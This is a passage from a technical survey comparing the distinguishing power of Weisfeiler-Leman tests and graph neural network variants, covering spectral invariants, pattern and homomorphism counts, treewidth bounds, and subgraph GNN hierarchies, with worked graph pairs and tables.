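| matrix product, transpose, the vector $\mathbf 1$, turning a vector into a diagonal matrix | same as 1-WL |
| the same and the trace | strictly between 1-WL and 3-WL |
| the same and the entrywise product of two matrices | same as 3-WL |

The trace of $A^k$, the sum of its diagonal entries, counts the closed walks of length $k$ and separates decalin from bicyclopentyl at $k=5$. A network that passes messages along edges can compute $A^3\mathbf 1$ by multiplying a vector by $A$ three times, but it never computes the matrix $A^3$ itself, so it cannot take the trace.

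Closed walks are also related to eigenvalues. The number of closed walks of length $k$ is the trace of $A^k$, which equals $\lambda_1^k+\dots+\lambda_n^k$, where $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $A$, called its spectrum. Two graphs with $n$ nodes have the same spectrum exactly when these sums agree for $k=1$ to $n$. Since $\chi(v,v)$ determines the closed walks at $v$, two graphs with the same 2-FWL colour counts have the same traces and so the same spectrum. Fürer compared spectral information with 2-FWL in 2010. Rattan and Seppelt later showed that a weaker test, 1-WL run once for each node with that node marked, also determines the spectrum.

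Traces do not help distinguish regular graphs that share a spectrum. If every node has degree $d$, then $A\mathbf 1=d\,\mathbf 1$, so every vector in a formula is a multiple of $\mathbf 1$ and every diagonal matrix is a multiple of the identity. The formulas then depend only on $n$, $d$ and the traces of powers of $A$. Balcilar and colleagues show that adding the entrywise product distinguishes one such pair of graphs, with degree four. The entrywise product of $A$ and $A^2$ contains the number of common neighbours for each edge and is zero elsewhere. A formula built from it gives 6032 for one graph and 5872 for the other.

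Another pair of this kind, the 4-cube and the Hoffman graph, helps show that traces and shortest paths are incomparable additions to 1-WL. The 4-cube has 16 nodes, one for each string of four bits, with an edge wherever two strings differ in one bit. The Hoffman graph has the same size, degree and spectrum, so traces do not separate the two. SPD-WL does, because every node of the 4-cube has exactly one node at distance four, while some nodes of the Hoffman graph have none. Traces separate the prism from $K_{3,3}$, since only the prism has triangles, but SPD-WL does not.

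| Pair | SPD-WL | RD-WL | 1-WL with traces | 3-WL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-cycle, two 4-cycles | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| the same with a hub added | no | yes | yes | yes |
| prism, $K_{3,3}$ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| decalin, bicyclopentyl | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| dodecahedron, Desargues graph | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4-cube, Hoffman graph | yes | yes | no | yes |
| rook's graph, Shrikhande graph | no | no | no | no |

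A single eigenvalue is sometimes enough to separate two graphs that 1-WL cannot. Balcilar and colleagues found that ChebNet, a network that rescales its input matrix by the largest eigenvalue of the graph's normalised Laplacian, can separate decalin from bicyclopentyl because their largest eigenvalues differ. For a connected graph, that eigenvalue equals 2 exactly when all cycles have even length, which is true of decalin but not of bicyclopentyl. When two graphs have the same largest eigenvalue, ChebNet is no stronger than 1-WL.

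### Tests that use the eigenvectors

A spectrum says nothing about individual nodes, but the eigenvectors do. For each distinct eigenvalue $\lambda$, let $P_\lambda$ be the matrix that projects onto the space of its eigenvectors. Then

$$A^k=\sum_\lambda \lambda^k P_\lambda ,$$

so the eigenvalues and the entries $P_\lambda(u,v)$ determine the number of walks of every length from $u$ to $v$. The reverse also holds, because each $P_\lambda$ is a polynomial in $A$ whose coefficients depend only on the spectrum.

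Fürer's invariants use these projections to measure the angles between each node's coordinate axis and the eigenvector spaces. The diagonal entries $P_\lambda(v,v)$ contain the same information as the numbers of closed walks at $v$. Arvind and colleagues extended the invariants to a hierarchy and described the whole hierarchy in terms of walk counts.

The spectral test that Zhang and others studied in 2024 also refines colours. It works like the Generalised Distance test, but uses the list of all $P_\lambda(v,u)$ in place of the distance $d(v,u)$. It is at least as strong as SPD-WL, because walk counts determine shortest-path distances. 3-WL is at least as strong as the spectral test, because 2-FWL determines the walk counts. *Weisfeiler-Leman Is Incomplete on Simple Spectrum Graphs, so Canonicalize Them* (Hordan, Dym and Seppelt, 2026) cites proofs that such tests lie strictly between 1-WL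 and 3-WL.

Hordan and colleagues prove that no fixed level of the WL hierarchy can decide isomorphism for all graphs whose eigenvalues are all different, a class that includes almost all random graphs. An algorithm can decide isomorphism for these graphs in time proportional to $n^3$. For every $k$, however, there are two non-isomorphic multigraphs with all eigenvalues different, and with a number of nodes proportional to $k$, that $k$-WL cannot separate. Because this holds for every $k$, the result does not depend on how the tests are numbered.

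The proof starts from a Fürer pair that $k$-WL cannot separate. These graphs have many repeated eigenvalues, so the proof does not use them directly. It writes the structure of each into a square matrix $X$ of integers whose columns are orthogonal to one another, and then forms

$$X\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N)\,X^{\top}$$

with suitably chosen integers $\lambda_i$. The columns of $X$ are the eigenvectors of the new matrix. A large enough value for the constant column makes all entries non-negative, so they can serve as numbers of parallel edges, and $k$-WL still fails on the result. Because the construction needs parallel edges and loops, the theorem does not settle the question for ordinary graphs with at most one edge between two nodes.

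The matrices $P_\lambda$ together determine the graph, so the spectral test loses information only when it collects their entries into multisets. One can instead give a network the eigenvectors themselves. But reversing an eigenvector's sign gives another valid eigenvector, so even a graph whose eigenvalues all differ has $2^n$ equally good descriptions. Hordan and colleagues' procedure PRiSM chooses the signs and the node order independently of the original numbering. If all eigenvalues differ, two graphs get the same description only if they are isomorphic. When eigenvalues repeat, PRiSM is a heuristic without this guarantee. This is the case for the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, whose sixteen eigenvalues take only the values 6, 2 and −2.

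## What do counts of triangles, cycles and cliques add?

Counts of small patterns can take a test beyond 3-WL, whereas distances, walks and eigenvalues cannot, because 2-FWL determines them all. A substructure test starts from a chosen list of patterns, such as triangles or 5-cycles. Each node is first labelled with the number of times it occurs in each pattern, and 1-WL then runs as usual. The test is at least as strong as 1-WL, because ignoring the counts gives back the 1-WL colours, and how much stronger it is depends on the patterns.

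### Counts as starting colours

The simplest pattern is the triangle. The starting colour of node $v$ is then $\tfrac12(A^3)_{vv}$, half the diagonal entry of $A^3$. *A Hierarchy of Graph Neural Networks Based on Learnable Local Features* puts the same diagonal into a network layer:

$$w_1AH+w_2\,\mathrm{diag}(A^3)\,H,$$

where $H$ holds the node vectors and training adjusts $w_1$ and $w_2$. On random graphs with 100 nodes and about 54 triangles each, a network with one such layer predicted the number of triangles with a mean squared error of 61, against 125 for always guessing the average.

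The paper also adds a term $A^2H$ and states that the network can then count 4-cycles, but it cannot count them exactly. In both the 8-cycle and the two 4-cycles, every node has two neighbours, four walks of two steps and no triangles, so the layer treats all the nodes alike. The extra term still reduced the error on random graphs to about a twelfth of the error from guessing the average, probably because the number of 4-cycles in a random graph depends closely on the degrees.

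Graph Substructure Networks, from *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting*, can count any list of patterns and also record a node's role in each pattern. For a path of three nodes, they count separately how often a node is an end and how often it is the middle. A second version puts the counts on edges. It is at least as strong, since the counts on a node's edges determine the count at the node. With triangles it is strictly stronger, because only the counts on edges separate the cuboctahedron from the diamond graph.

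*Graph Neural Networks with Local Graph Parameters* (Barceló, Geerts and colleagues, 2021) uses homomorphism counts instead. A homomorphism is a map from the pattern to the graph that sends edges to edges, and it may send different pattern nodes to the same node. The count at $v$ includes only homomorphisms that send a chosen pattern node, the root, to $v$. For cliques, the two kinds of count differ only by a constant factor, because a homomorphism cannot send adjacent nodes to the same node, but for cycles the difference matters.

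On the example pairs, a single well-chosen pattern is enough:

| Pair | Pattern | Copies at each node of the first graph | Copies at each node of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| prism, $K_{3,3}$ | triangle | 1 | 0 |
| 8-cycle, two 4-cycles | 4-cycle | 0 | 1 |
| decalin, bicyclopentyl | 5-cycle | 0 | 1 |
| skip-link rings with 11 nodes, skips 2 and 3 | triangle | 3 | 0 |
| rook's graph, Shrikhande graph | 4-clique | 2 | 0 |

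Counting a given pattern may distinguish one pair of graphs but not another. Counting triangles does not help with the 8-cycle, and counting 4-cliques helps only with the last pair in the table.

Counting longer cycles always makes the test stronger, since counts of $k$-cycles separate a ring of $2k$ nodes from two rings of $k$ nodes and counts of shorter cycles do not. The same pair shows that no finite list of patterns can give the test the full power of 3-WL. If $k$ is larger than every pattern on the list, a copy of a connected pattern covers only part of a ring, and any such part looks the same in both graphs. Barceló and colleagues prove the corresponding result for every higher level of the hierarchy.

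### The treewidth theorem

In 1967 Lovász proved that two graphs are isomorphic exactly when every pattern graph has the same number of homomorphisms into both. Restricting the patterns gives weaker tests, such as 1-WL and 2-FWL. Dell, Grohe and Rattan (2018), in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman*, proved that 1-WL fails to separate two graphs exactly when every tree has the same number of homomorphisms into both. The same holds for 2-FWL with graphs of treewidth at most 2 in place of trees. Dvořák had found the connection in 2010, and *Homomorphism Indistinguishability Beyond Graphs* (2026) describes the two discoveries as independent.

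Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree decomposition arranges sets of nodes, called bags, in a tree. Both ends of each edge must appear together in at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given node must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. Trees with at least one edge have treewidth 1 and cycles have treewidth 2. The 4-clique has treewidth 3, because some bag has to contain all four of its nodes.

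One direction of the theorem for trees is a short recursion. Let $T$ be a tree with root $r$, and let $T_1,\dots,T_j$ be the branches that hang from the root. A map that sends $r$ to $v$ sends the top of each branch to some neighbour of $v$, independently of the other branches, so

$$\hom(T,v)=\prod_{i=1}^{j}\ \sum_{u\in N(v)}\hom(T_i,u).$$

If the colours after $t$ rounds determine the homomorphism counts for trees of height $t$, then the colours after $t+1$ rounds determine them for trees of height $t+1$. For example, a tree with $p$ nodes has $nd^{\,p-1}$ homomorphisms into any graph with $n$ nodes, all of degree $d$.

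For the other direction, Dell and colleagues treat each colour as the tree of walks it describes. They write every tree's homomorphism count as a sum over colours, weighted by how many nodes have each colour. They show that these equations determine the weights, so graphs with equal tree counts have equal colour counts. A single run of 1-WL therefore checks all the infinitely many trees.

For treewidth 2, the recursion runs over pairs of nodes. Suppose three patterns each have two marked nodes, and let $X(u,w)$, $Y(w,v)$ and $Z(u,v)$ count the maps that send the marked nodes to the pairs in brackets. Joining the patterns into a triangle gives a larger pattern with

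$$Z(u,v)\sum_{w}X(u,w)\,Y(w,v)$$

maps. This sum uses exactly what 2-FWL collects, the colours of $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$ together for every $w$. Repeating the step builds every pattern of treewidth at most 2. The walk counts that bound the distance tests are the special case in which the pattern is a path.

### From homomorphisms to subgraphs

Chemists want the number of rings in a molecule, and a homomorphism count includes maps that fold a ring onto itself. For the 4-cycle, we can subtract these maps directly. A map from the 4-cycle may keep all four nodes distinct, merge one pair of opposite nodes, which leaves a path of two edges, or merge both pairs, which leaves a single edge. The number of homomorphisms is the number of closed walks of four steps, so

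$$\mathrm{trace}(A^4)=8\,C_4+2\sum_v d_v(d_v-1)+2m,$$

where $C_4$ is the number of 4-cycles and $d_v$ is the degree of $v$. For the 8-cycle this reads $48=0+32+16$, and for the two 4-cycles it reads $64=16+32+16$.

The images of a pattern are the pattern itself and all graphs that result from merging its non-adjacent nodes. Lovász showed that the number of copies of any pattern is a fixed combination of the homomorphism counts of its images. In *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance*, Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues (2018) pointed out that 3-WL therefore determines the number of copies if all the images have treewidth at most 2, but they left open whether the converse holds. In *Homomorphism-Distinguishing Closedness for Graphs of Bounded Tree-Width*, Neuen (2023) used Fürer pairs to prove that it does, at every level of the hierarchy. If some image has too large a treewidth for a test, the test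 fails to separate some two graphs that contain different numbers of copies.

1-WL can count the copies of a pattern only if every homomorphic image of the pattern is a forest. Merging the ends of a four-node path gives a triangle, so 1-WL cannot count such paths. For example, a hexagon contains six of them and two disjoint triangles contain none, but 1-WL cannot distinguish these two graphs. The only patterns it can count are stars and a pair of disjoint edges, with or without added isolated nodes. The node degrees determine both counts, so the subgraph counts of fixed patterns that 1-WL determines add no information to a list of degrees.

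A graph has treewidth above 2 exactly when deleting and contracting edges can turn it into $K_4$, the 4-clique. This explains why 3-WL can count cycles only up to length 7. An image of a cycle is a graph whose edges can all be covered by a closed walk of the same length as the cycle. The graph $K_4$ has six edges, with three at each node. A closed walk enters a node as often as it leaves, so it uses an even number of edge ends there and must repeat an edge at each of the four nodes. Each repeated edge touches two nodes, so the walk needs at least two repeats and therefore at least eight steps. Larger graphs that contract to $K_4$ need even longer walks.

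Fürer (2017), in *On the Combinatorial Power of the Weisfeiler-Lehman Algorithm*, showed that 2-FWL determines the number of cycles of each length up to 6 but not of length 8. Arvind and colleagues showed that it also does so for length 7. They also prove that the limit is higher in graphs without short cycles: if the shortest cycle has length $g$, 3-WL determines the number of cycles of every length up to $2g+1$. A graph that contracts to $K_4$ contains four cycles made of six paths, with each path in two of the cycles. Each cycle has at least $g$ edges, so the graph has at least $2g$ edges, and a closed walk that covers it has at least $2g+2$ steps.

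The same argument applies to paths and to sets of disjoint edges. A walk that starts and ends at different nodes can use an odd number of edge ends at those two nodes, so it can cover every edge of $K_4$ in seven steps, repeating only one edge. The shortest path that 3-WL cannot count therefore has eight nodes. For disjoint edges, at least six are needed to merge into $K_4$, one for each of its edges.

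| Pattern | 1-WL determines the number of copies | 3-WL determines the number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| stars | all sizes | all sizes |
| disjoint edges | up to 2 edges | up to 5 edges |
| paths | up to 3 nodes | up to 7 nodes |
| cycles | none | up to length 7 |
| cliques | up to 2 nodes | up to 3 nodes |

The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph confirm these limits. Arvind and colleagues report that the rook's graph contains 96,000 sets of six disjoint edges and the Shrikhande graph contains 95,872. The only homomorphic image of six disjoint edges with treewidth above 2 is $K_4$, and working out its coefficient shows that each 4-clique adds 16 to the count. The rook's graph has eight 4-cliques and the Shrikhande graph has none, which accounts for the whole difference of 128. The graphs also differ in their number of eight-node paths, with 275,616 in the rook's graph and 274,560 in the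 Shrikhande graph.

### When a substructure test stays below 3-WL

These limits concern totals for a whole graph, but a substructure test uses counts at single nodes. *Local WL Invariance and Hidden Shades of Regularity* (Fuhlbrück, Köbler and Verbitsky, 2020) shows that the same limits apply to these counts. If 3-WL determines the number of copies of a pattern in a graph, the final colour $\chi(v,v)$ determines how many of them contain $v$ in a given role. Counting copies at a marked node requires a tree decomposition of the pattern with that node in some bag, and every tree decomposition has such a bag. The same holds for the two ends of an edge. The cycle-length limit of seven is also exact for single nodes. In one strongly regular graph with 25 nodes, all nodes have the same 2-FWL colour, but one node lies in 5,201,448 8-cycles and another in 5,201,580.

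2-FWL fails to determine counts of simpler patterns when the counts are attached to two non-adjacent nodes, because requiring a bag with both nodes has the same effect as adding an edge between them. A diamond has treewidth 2, but adding an edge between its tips turns it into $K_4$, which has treewidth 3. In the Shrikhande graph, 2-FWL gives all non-adjacent pairs the same colour, although only some of them are the tips of a diamond. The number of 6-cycles on which the two nodes are two steps apart also differs, with 72 for some non-adjacent pairs and 74 for others.

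Since $\chi(v,v)$ determines the starting colour of $v$, the simulation used for NC-1-WL covers the remaining rounds. Together with Neuen's theorem, this shows that a test with homomorphism counts stays below 3-WL if and only if all its patterns have treewidth at most 2, and that a test with subgraph counts does so if and only if all images of its patterns have treewidth at most 2. Barceló and colleagues had already proved the result for homomorphism counts, except for some patterns of larger treewidth that can fold onto a smaller part of themselves.

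Homomorphism counts and subgraph counts of the same pattern can therefore fall on different sides of 3-WL. Barceló and colleagues used cycles of up to ten nodes in experiments on molecules. The homomorphism counts of these cycles stay below 3-WL in distinguishing power because every cycle has treewidth 2, but the subgraph counts of 8-cycles exceed it.

Either kind of count, applied to 4-cliques, makes the test incomparable with 3-WL. The test separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, but not the hexagon from the two triangles, because neither of those graphs contains a 4-clique.

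Some counts include only induced copies, where the chosen nodes have no edges between them except those of the pattern. Induced counts pass 3-WL much earlier. A 4-cycle may have no chord, one chord or two, and sorting the cases gives

$$\text{induced 4-cycles}=\text{4-cycles}-\text{diamonds}+3\cdot\text{4-cliques}.$$

The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph both have 60 4-cycles and 48 diamonds, but the rook's graph has 36 induced 4-cycles and the Shrikhande graph has 12. *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting* counts induced cycles with at most six nodes. In a collection of strongly regular graphs with up to 35 nodes, these counts separate all the graphs when attached to edges and nearly all when attached to nodes. This is consistent with the limit of seven because that limit applies to ordinary cycles, and ordinary cycles of the same lengths separate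 none of the graphs with the same parameters.

Papp and Wattenhofer define the strongest test of this kind, which counts every connected induced pattern with up to $k$ nodes. With $k=3$ it adds nothing beyond triangle counts, because the degrees and the triangles determine the number of induced three-node paths. With $k=4$ it is incomparable with 3-WL. The number of patterns grows quickly, from six connected graphs with four nodes to 853 with seven.

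### Passing colours over cliques and cycles

A count at a node does not record which other nodes are in the pattern. In 2021, Bodnar, Frasca and colleagues designed tests that colour the patterns themselves. Their simplicial test, from *Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Topological*, colours every clique, including single nodes and edges. Each round updates a clique's colour using the colours of the cliques inside it that have one node fewer. The update also uses the colours of same-size cliques that lie with it in a clique one node larger, each paired with the colour of that larger clique. For a single node, these same-size cliques are its neighbours, whose colours 1-WL also uses.

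The simplicial test is strictly stronger than 1-WL and incomparable with 3-WL. It separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, but on graphs without triangles it colours only nodes and edges and is only as powerful as 1-WL.

The cellular test, from *Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Cellular*, also colours cycles up to a chosen length, so information can pass between atoms on opposite sides of a ring through the ring's colour. With induced cycles of length 4, it separates the 8-cycle from the two 4-cycles. It also separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, which have 36 and 12 such cycles respectively. It is still incomparable with 3-WL, because 3-WL can separate one ring from two rings half its size, and the cellular test cannot when the smaller rings are longer than the chosen length.

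Paolino, Maskey and colleagues (2024), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Loopy*, keep one colour per node but read the colours around each cycle in order. Let $P_q(v)$ be the set of paths with $q$ edges that join two neighbours of $v$, avoid $v$ and visit no node twice. Adding $v$ to such a path closes a cycle of length $q+2$. The $r$-loopy test uses

$$c^{t+1}(v)=\big(c^t(v),\{\!\{c^t(u):u\in N(v)\}\!\},\{\!\{c^t(p):p\in P_1(v)\}\!\},\dots,\{\!\{c^t(p):p\in P_r(v)\}\!\}\big),$$

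where $c^t(p)$ lists the colours along the path $p$. With $r=1$ the paths are the edges among the neighbours, so this is NC-1-WL. Larger values of $r$ give a hierarchy of tests that count cycles up to length $r+2$.

The limit of seven determines how the loopy tests compare with 3-WL. Up to $r=5$, the tests use cycles of at most seven nodes, and the argument about images still works when the nodes have colours, so 3-WL is strictly stronger. From $r=6$ on, they count 8-cycles, which separate the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, so they are incomparable with 3-WL. Paolino and colleagues prove that no fixed level of the WL hierarchy bounds the loopy tests for every $r$. This agrees with a theorem of Arvind and colleagues that each level can detect the presence of cycles of only finitely many lengths.

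### Who chooses the patterns?

Ordinary training does not find the patterns. Barceló and colleagues write that "Patterns are not learned", so someone has to supply them along with the graph. *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting* calls the choice of the best collection of patterns an open problem.

Knowledge of the subject is one guide to which patterns to count. Rings matter in chemistry and cliques in social networks. On ZINC, a set of about 12,000 molecules, Barceló and colleagues found that triangle counts reduced one network's error only from 0.47 to 0.45, whereas counts of 6-cycles, which are common in organic molecules, reduced it to 0.31.

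Choosing the patterns that best tell nodes apart is less reliable, because how well a pattern separates nodes is a poor guide to how useful it is for prediction. In experiments with Graph Substructure Networks on the same molecules, counts of paths and trees gave more nodes a unique description than counts of cycles did, and the networks that used them fitted their training data better. On new molecules, however, those networks did about as well as a network without counts, and the network with cycle counts did much better.

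Some theorems narrow the choice of patterns to count. Joining two patterns at their roots adds nothing new, because the homomorphism count of the result is the product of the two counts. For example, the count for a bow tie of two triangles that share a root is the square of the triangle count. However, adding the next larger clique to a list of cliques always makes the test more powerful, as does adding an odd cycle of length five or more. These rules remove redundant patterns, but they do not determine which of the remaining ones a task needs.

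More recent work uses a basis of patterns instead of a single pattern. *Homomorphism Counts for Graph Neural Networks* (2024), by Jin and colleagues, proposes giving the network the homomorphism counts of all images of the target pattern. A 5-cycle has three images: itself, a triangle with an extra edge attached, and a triangle. The hexagon and the two triangles contain no 5-cycles, so the subgraph count does not separate them, but the count for the triangle in the basis does. The usual method of counting subgraphs through homomorphisms computes these numbers anyway, and the network can learn how to combine them.

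*Homomorphism Counts as Structural Encodings for Graph Learning* (2024) uses this reasoning to argue that homomorphism counts are broadly informative, because many quantities of interest are combinations of them. But the basis resolves only part of the objection, because someone still has to choose the target. For a clique, the basis adds nothing, since a clique's only homomorphic image is itself.

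The cellular and loopy tests replace the list of patterns with a maximum cycle length, which is easier to choose. They still exclude patterns such as cliques unless the designer adds them. Using a long list is also practical on many sparse graphs. Checking every set of $k$ nodes in a graph of $n$ nodes takes about $n^k$ steps, but counting programs skip most of these sets. Barceló and colleagues counted all cliques of three to five nodes at every node of a collaboration network with more than 235,000 nodes in under three minutes.

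## What do cheaper tests that colour pairs of nodes add?

Unlike a substructure test, node marking does not require anyone to choose patterns. It gives one node a special colour, runs 1-WL, and repeats this for every other node, so a graph with $n$ nodes yields $n$ results. The test separates two graphs if their multisets of results differ.

### Marking a node in the hexagon and the triangles

Mark one node of the hexagon and one node of the two triangles. After the first round, either graph has one marked node, two nodes next to it (near) and three others (far), so the colour counts still agree. The second round collects these colours:

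| Colour after round one | Nodes | Neighbours in the two triangles | Neighbours in the hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| marked | 1 | near, near | near, near |
| near | 2 | marked, near | marked, far |
| far | 3 | far, far | near, far (two nodes); far, far (one node) |

The marked node's two neighbours are adjacent to each other in a triangle but not in the hexagon, so the second round separates the graphs. It doesn't matter here which node is marked, because all nodes within each graph look alike.

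A subgraph network does the same with message passing in place of 1-WL. *Understanding and Extending Subgraph GNNs by Rethinking Their Symmetries* (Frasca, Bronstein and colleagues, 2022) describes other ways to make the copies. A network can delete one node from each copy, or keep only the nodes within $h$ steps of one node (its ego-net), with or without a mark on that node. Zhang and colleagues prove that marking nodes in the whole graph is at least as strong as any of these. The mark's effect spreads one step per round, so the colour of a node $v$ eventually determines its distance from the marked node $u$. A test can then ignore $u$, as if it were deleted, or ignore everything more than $h$ steps from $u$.

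### Marked copies as colours on pairs

Let $c(u,v)$ be the colour of $v$ in the copy where $u$ carries the mark. Running 1-WL on all the copies is then a single test on ordered pairs:

$$c^{t+1}(u,v)=\big(c^t(u,v),\ \{\!\{c^t(u,w):w\in N(v)\}\!\}\big).$$

The machine-learning 2-WL also collects the colours $c(u,w)$, but for all nodes $w$, and it is only as strong as 1-WL. The multiset over all $w$ is the same for every $v$, so it contains no information about where $v$ lies. Collecting only the colours for neighbours $w$ of $v$ gives a stronger test, because that multiset depends on the edges at $v$.

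The test stores $n^2$ colours, as many as 2-FWL, but each round takes only $2m$ look-ups per copy, or $2nm$ in total, compared with $2n^3$ for 2-FWL. In the graph with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 edges, a round takes 400 million look-ups, or 0.4 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for 2-FWL. In a nearly complete graph, $2nm$ is about $n^3$, so marking only halves the number of look-ups.

Memory use is harder to reduce, because a network still needs a vector for each pair. Ego-nets help by including only nearby nodes. In a graph of 10,000 nodes where each has 52 others within three steps, the ego-nets contain 530,000 nodes in total instead of 100 million. But ego-nets of any fixed depth, like other neighbourhoods of limited size, cannot distinguish a long enough ring from two rings half its size.

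Even this simplest form of marking is quite strong on whole graphs. Like 2-FWL, it determines the number of walks of every length from $u$ to $v$, because these numbers can be computed recursively using only the neighbours of $v$. It therefore also determines the graph's spectrum.

This is enough to separate the prism from $K_{3,3}$, the 8-cycle from the two 4-cycles (with or without a hub), decalin from bicyclopentyl, and all 45 pairs of 41-node skip-link rings. It also separates the dodecahedron from the Desargues graph. The 4-cube and the Hoffman graph have the same spectrum but different distances, so it separates them too. For the two pairs built from the cuboctahedron, two rounds in a marked copy show how the marked node's neighbours are connected to each other. Node marking thus separates every pair in the earlier tables that 3-WL separates.

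### Eight things an update can read

In the simplest form, the copies never exchange information. Many networks add some exchange, and Zhang and colleagues classify the options. The update of $c(u,v)$ can read eight things:

| What the update reads | In the copy marked at $u$ | From other copies |
|---|---|---|
| single colours | $c(u,v)$, $c(u,u)$ | $c(v,v)$, $c(v,u)$ |
| global multiset | $c(u,w)$ for all $w$ | $c(w,v)$ for all $w$ |
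| local multiset | $c(u,w)$ for neighbours $w$ of $v$ | $c(w,v)$ for neighbours $w$ of $u$ |

The tests can also pool the final colours in two orders. Vertex-subgraph pooling (VS) collects the colours within each copy, then across copies. Subgraph-vertex pooling (SV) collects each node's colours across all copies, then across nodes.

Every test in the classification reads $c(u,v)$ and at least one local multiset. That leaves 96 update rules, or 192 tests with the two pooling orders. Zhang and colleagues prove that these tests have only six levels of power on connected graphs.

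Most of the reduction takes a few steps. Swapping $u$ and $v$ turns a test with one pooling order into an equally strong test with the other, so we can assume that the update uses the local multiset in its own copy. The other colours in that copy then don't make the test stronger, because repeated local updates carry information through the whole copy and the mark identifies $c(u,u)$.

The global multiset from other copies includes $c(v,v)$, which the mark again makes identifiable, and the local multiset from other copies determines the global one after enough rounds. Reading $c(v,u)$ is as good as reading that local multiset. The test updates the reversed pair $(v,u)$ in its own copy by collecting $c(v,w)$ for the neighbours $w$ of $u$, and reversing those pairs gives the colours $c(w,v)$ in the local multiset.

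This leaves four choices for what the update takes from other copies: nothing, $c(v,v)$, the global multiset or the local multiset. The pooling order matters only for the first two, where SV pooling is stronger because it keeps together the colours that one node has in different copies. With either multiset, the update already collects these colours.

| Class | What it reads from other copies | Pooling | Networks with this power |
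|---|---|---|---|
| SWL(VS) | nothing | VS | ID-GNN, NGNN, DS-GNN, ReconstructionGNN |
| SWL(SV) | nothing | SV | OSAN |
| PSWL(VS) | $c(v,v)$ | VS | GNN-AK |
| PSWL(SV) | $c(v,v)$ | SV | none listed |
| GSWL | $c(w,v)$ for all $w$ | either | ESAN, SUN, GNN-AK-ctx |
| SSWL | $c(w,v)$ for neighbours $w$ of $u$ | either | RelGN(2), GNN-SSWL |

SWL stands for "subgraph WL", and P, G and S stand for "single-point", "global" and "symmetrised". The placements are for versions of the networks that mark nodes in the whole graph. ID-GNN and NGNN use ego-nets instead, so they can be weaker in practice than their row suggests.

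ESAN here means DSS-GNN, the stronger of the two networks in *Equivariant Subgraph Aggregation Networks*. The other, DS-GNN, processes the copies independently.

Adding operations does not always make a network more powerful. SUN uses twelve kinds of aggregation per layer and ESAN uses four, but they have the same power. RelGN(2) with node marking has 39 operations, and Zhang and colleagues' GNN-SSWL matches its power with three.

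### What one colour from another copy adds

The colour $c(v,v)$ summarises the copy in which $v$ is marked. PSWL(VS) reads this colour, which makes it strictly stronger than SPD-WL, the test that uses shortest-path distances. SWL(VS) and SWL(SV) do not read it, and both are incomparable with SPD-WL.

An induction on rounds shows that PSWL can simulate SPD-WL on connected graphs. Suppose that, for every node $v$, the colour $c(v,v)$ determines the SPD-WL colour of $v$ after $t$ rounds. Then $c(u,v)$ determines the distance from $u$ to $v$ and, because PSWL uses $c(v,v)$ to update $c(u,v)$, also the SPD-WL colour of $v$. Local updates spread this information through the copy marked at $u$ until $c(u,u)$ determines the distances and colours for all $v$. SPD-WL uses exactly this information to update the colour of $u$ in its next round. The induction fails for SWL because the copy marked at $u$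 need not determine the distances from $v$ to all the other nodes.

The same induction shows that PSWL(VS) is at least as strong as both NC-1-WL and 1-WL with common-neighbour counts on edges. In the copy marked at $u$, the colours determine which neighbours of $u$ are adjacent to each other, and $c(v,v)$ gives each neighbour's own colour.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that PSWL(VS) is strictly stronger than a distance test that combines shortest paths with hitting times, where the hitting time is the average number of steps a random walker takes to go from one node to another. PSWL(VS) also detects all cut nodes and cut edges. SSWL also determines resistance distances, and they suspect that PSWL does too but leave this open.

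### Reading both legs together

SSWL collects the colours $c(u,w)$ and $c(w,v)$ in separate multisets. Morris and others had already proposed this update in 2020 as δ-2-LWL, a sparse version of 2-WL. Their test initially colours each pair by whether its nodes are identical, adjacent or non-adjacent, and it pools all pairs at once, but Zhang and colleagues prove it is exactly as strong as SSWL.

2-FWL keeps the two colours together for each intermediate node $w$. Zhang and colleagues define two cheaper tests that do the same for fewer nodes:

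$$c^{t+1}(u,v)=\big(c^t(u,v),\ \{\!\{(c^t(u,w),c^t(w,v)):w\in S\}\!\}\big).$$

| Test | The set $S$ | Look-ups per round on the 10,000-node graph |
|---|---|---|
| LFWL(2) | $v$ and its neighbours | 1 billion |
| SLFWL(2) | $u$, $v$ and the neighbours of both | at most 2 billion |
| 2-FWL | all nodes | 2 trillion |

LFWL(2) is at least as strong as PSWL(VS). The neighbours of $v$ supply the local multiset, and the entry for $w=v$ supplies $c(v,v)$. SLFWL(2) is at least as strong as SSWL because it reads the same colours in joint entries. The next table gives every relation among the nine tests:

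| Test | Strictly stronger tests | Incomparable tests |
|---|---|---|
| SWL(VS) | all the others | none |
| SWL(SV) | PSWL(SV), GSWL, SSWL, SLFWL(2), 2-FWL | PSWL(VS), LFWL(2) |
| PSWL(VS) | PSWL(SV), GSWL, SSWL, LFWL(2), SLFWL(2), 2-FWL | SWL(SV) |
| PSWL(SV) | GSWL, SSWL, SLFWL(2), 2-FWL | LFWL(2) |
| GSWL | SSWL, SLFWL(2), 2-FWL | LFWL(2) |
| SSWL | SLFWL(2), 2-FWL | LFWL(2) |
| LFWL(2) | SLFWL(2), 2-FWL | SWL(SV), PSWL(SV), GSWL, SSWL |
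| SLFWL(2) | 2-FWL | none |
| 2-FWL | none | none |

None of the small pairs from the earlier tables can prove any of these inclusions strict, because SWL(VS) already separates every one of those pairs that 2-FWL separates. Zhang and colleagues use specially built Fürer pairs instead.

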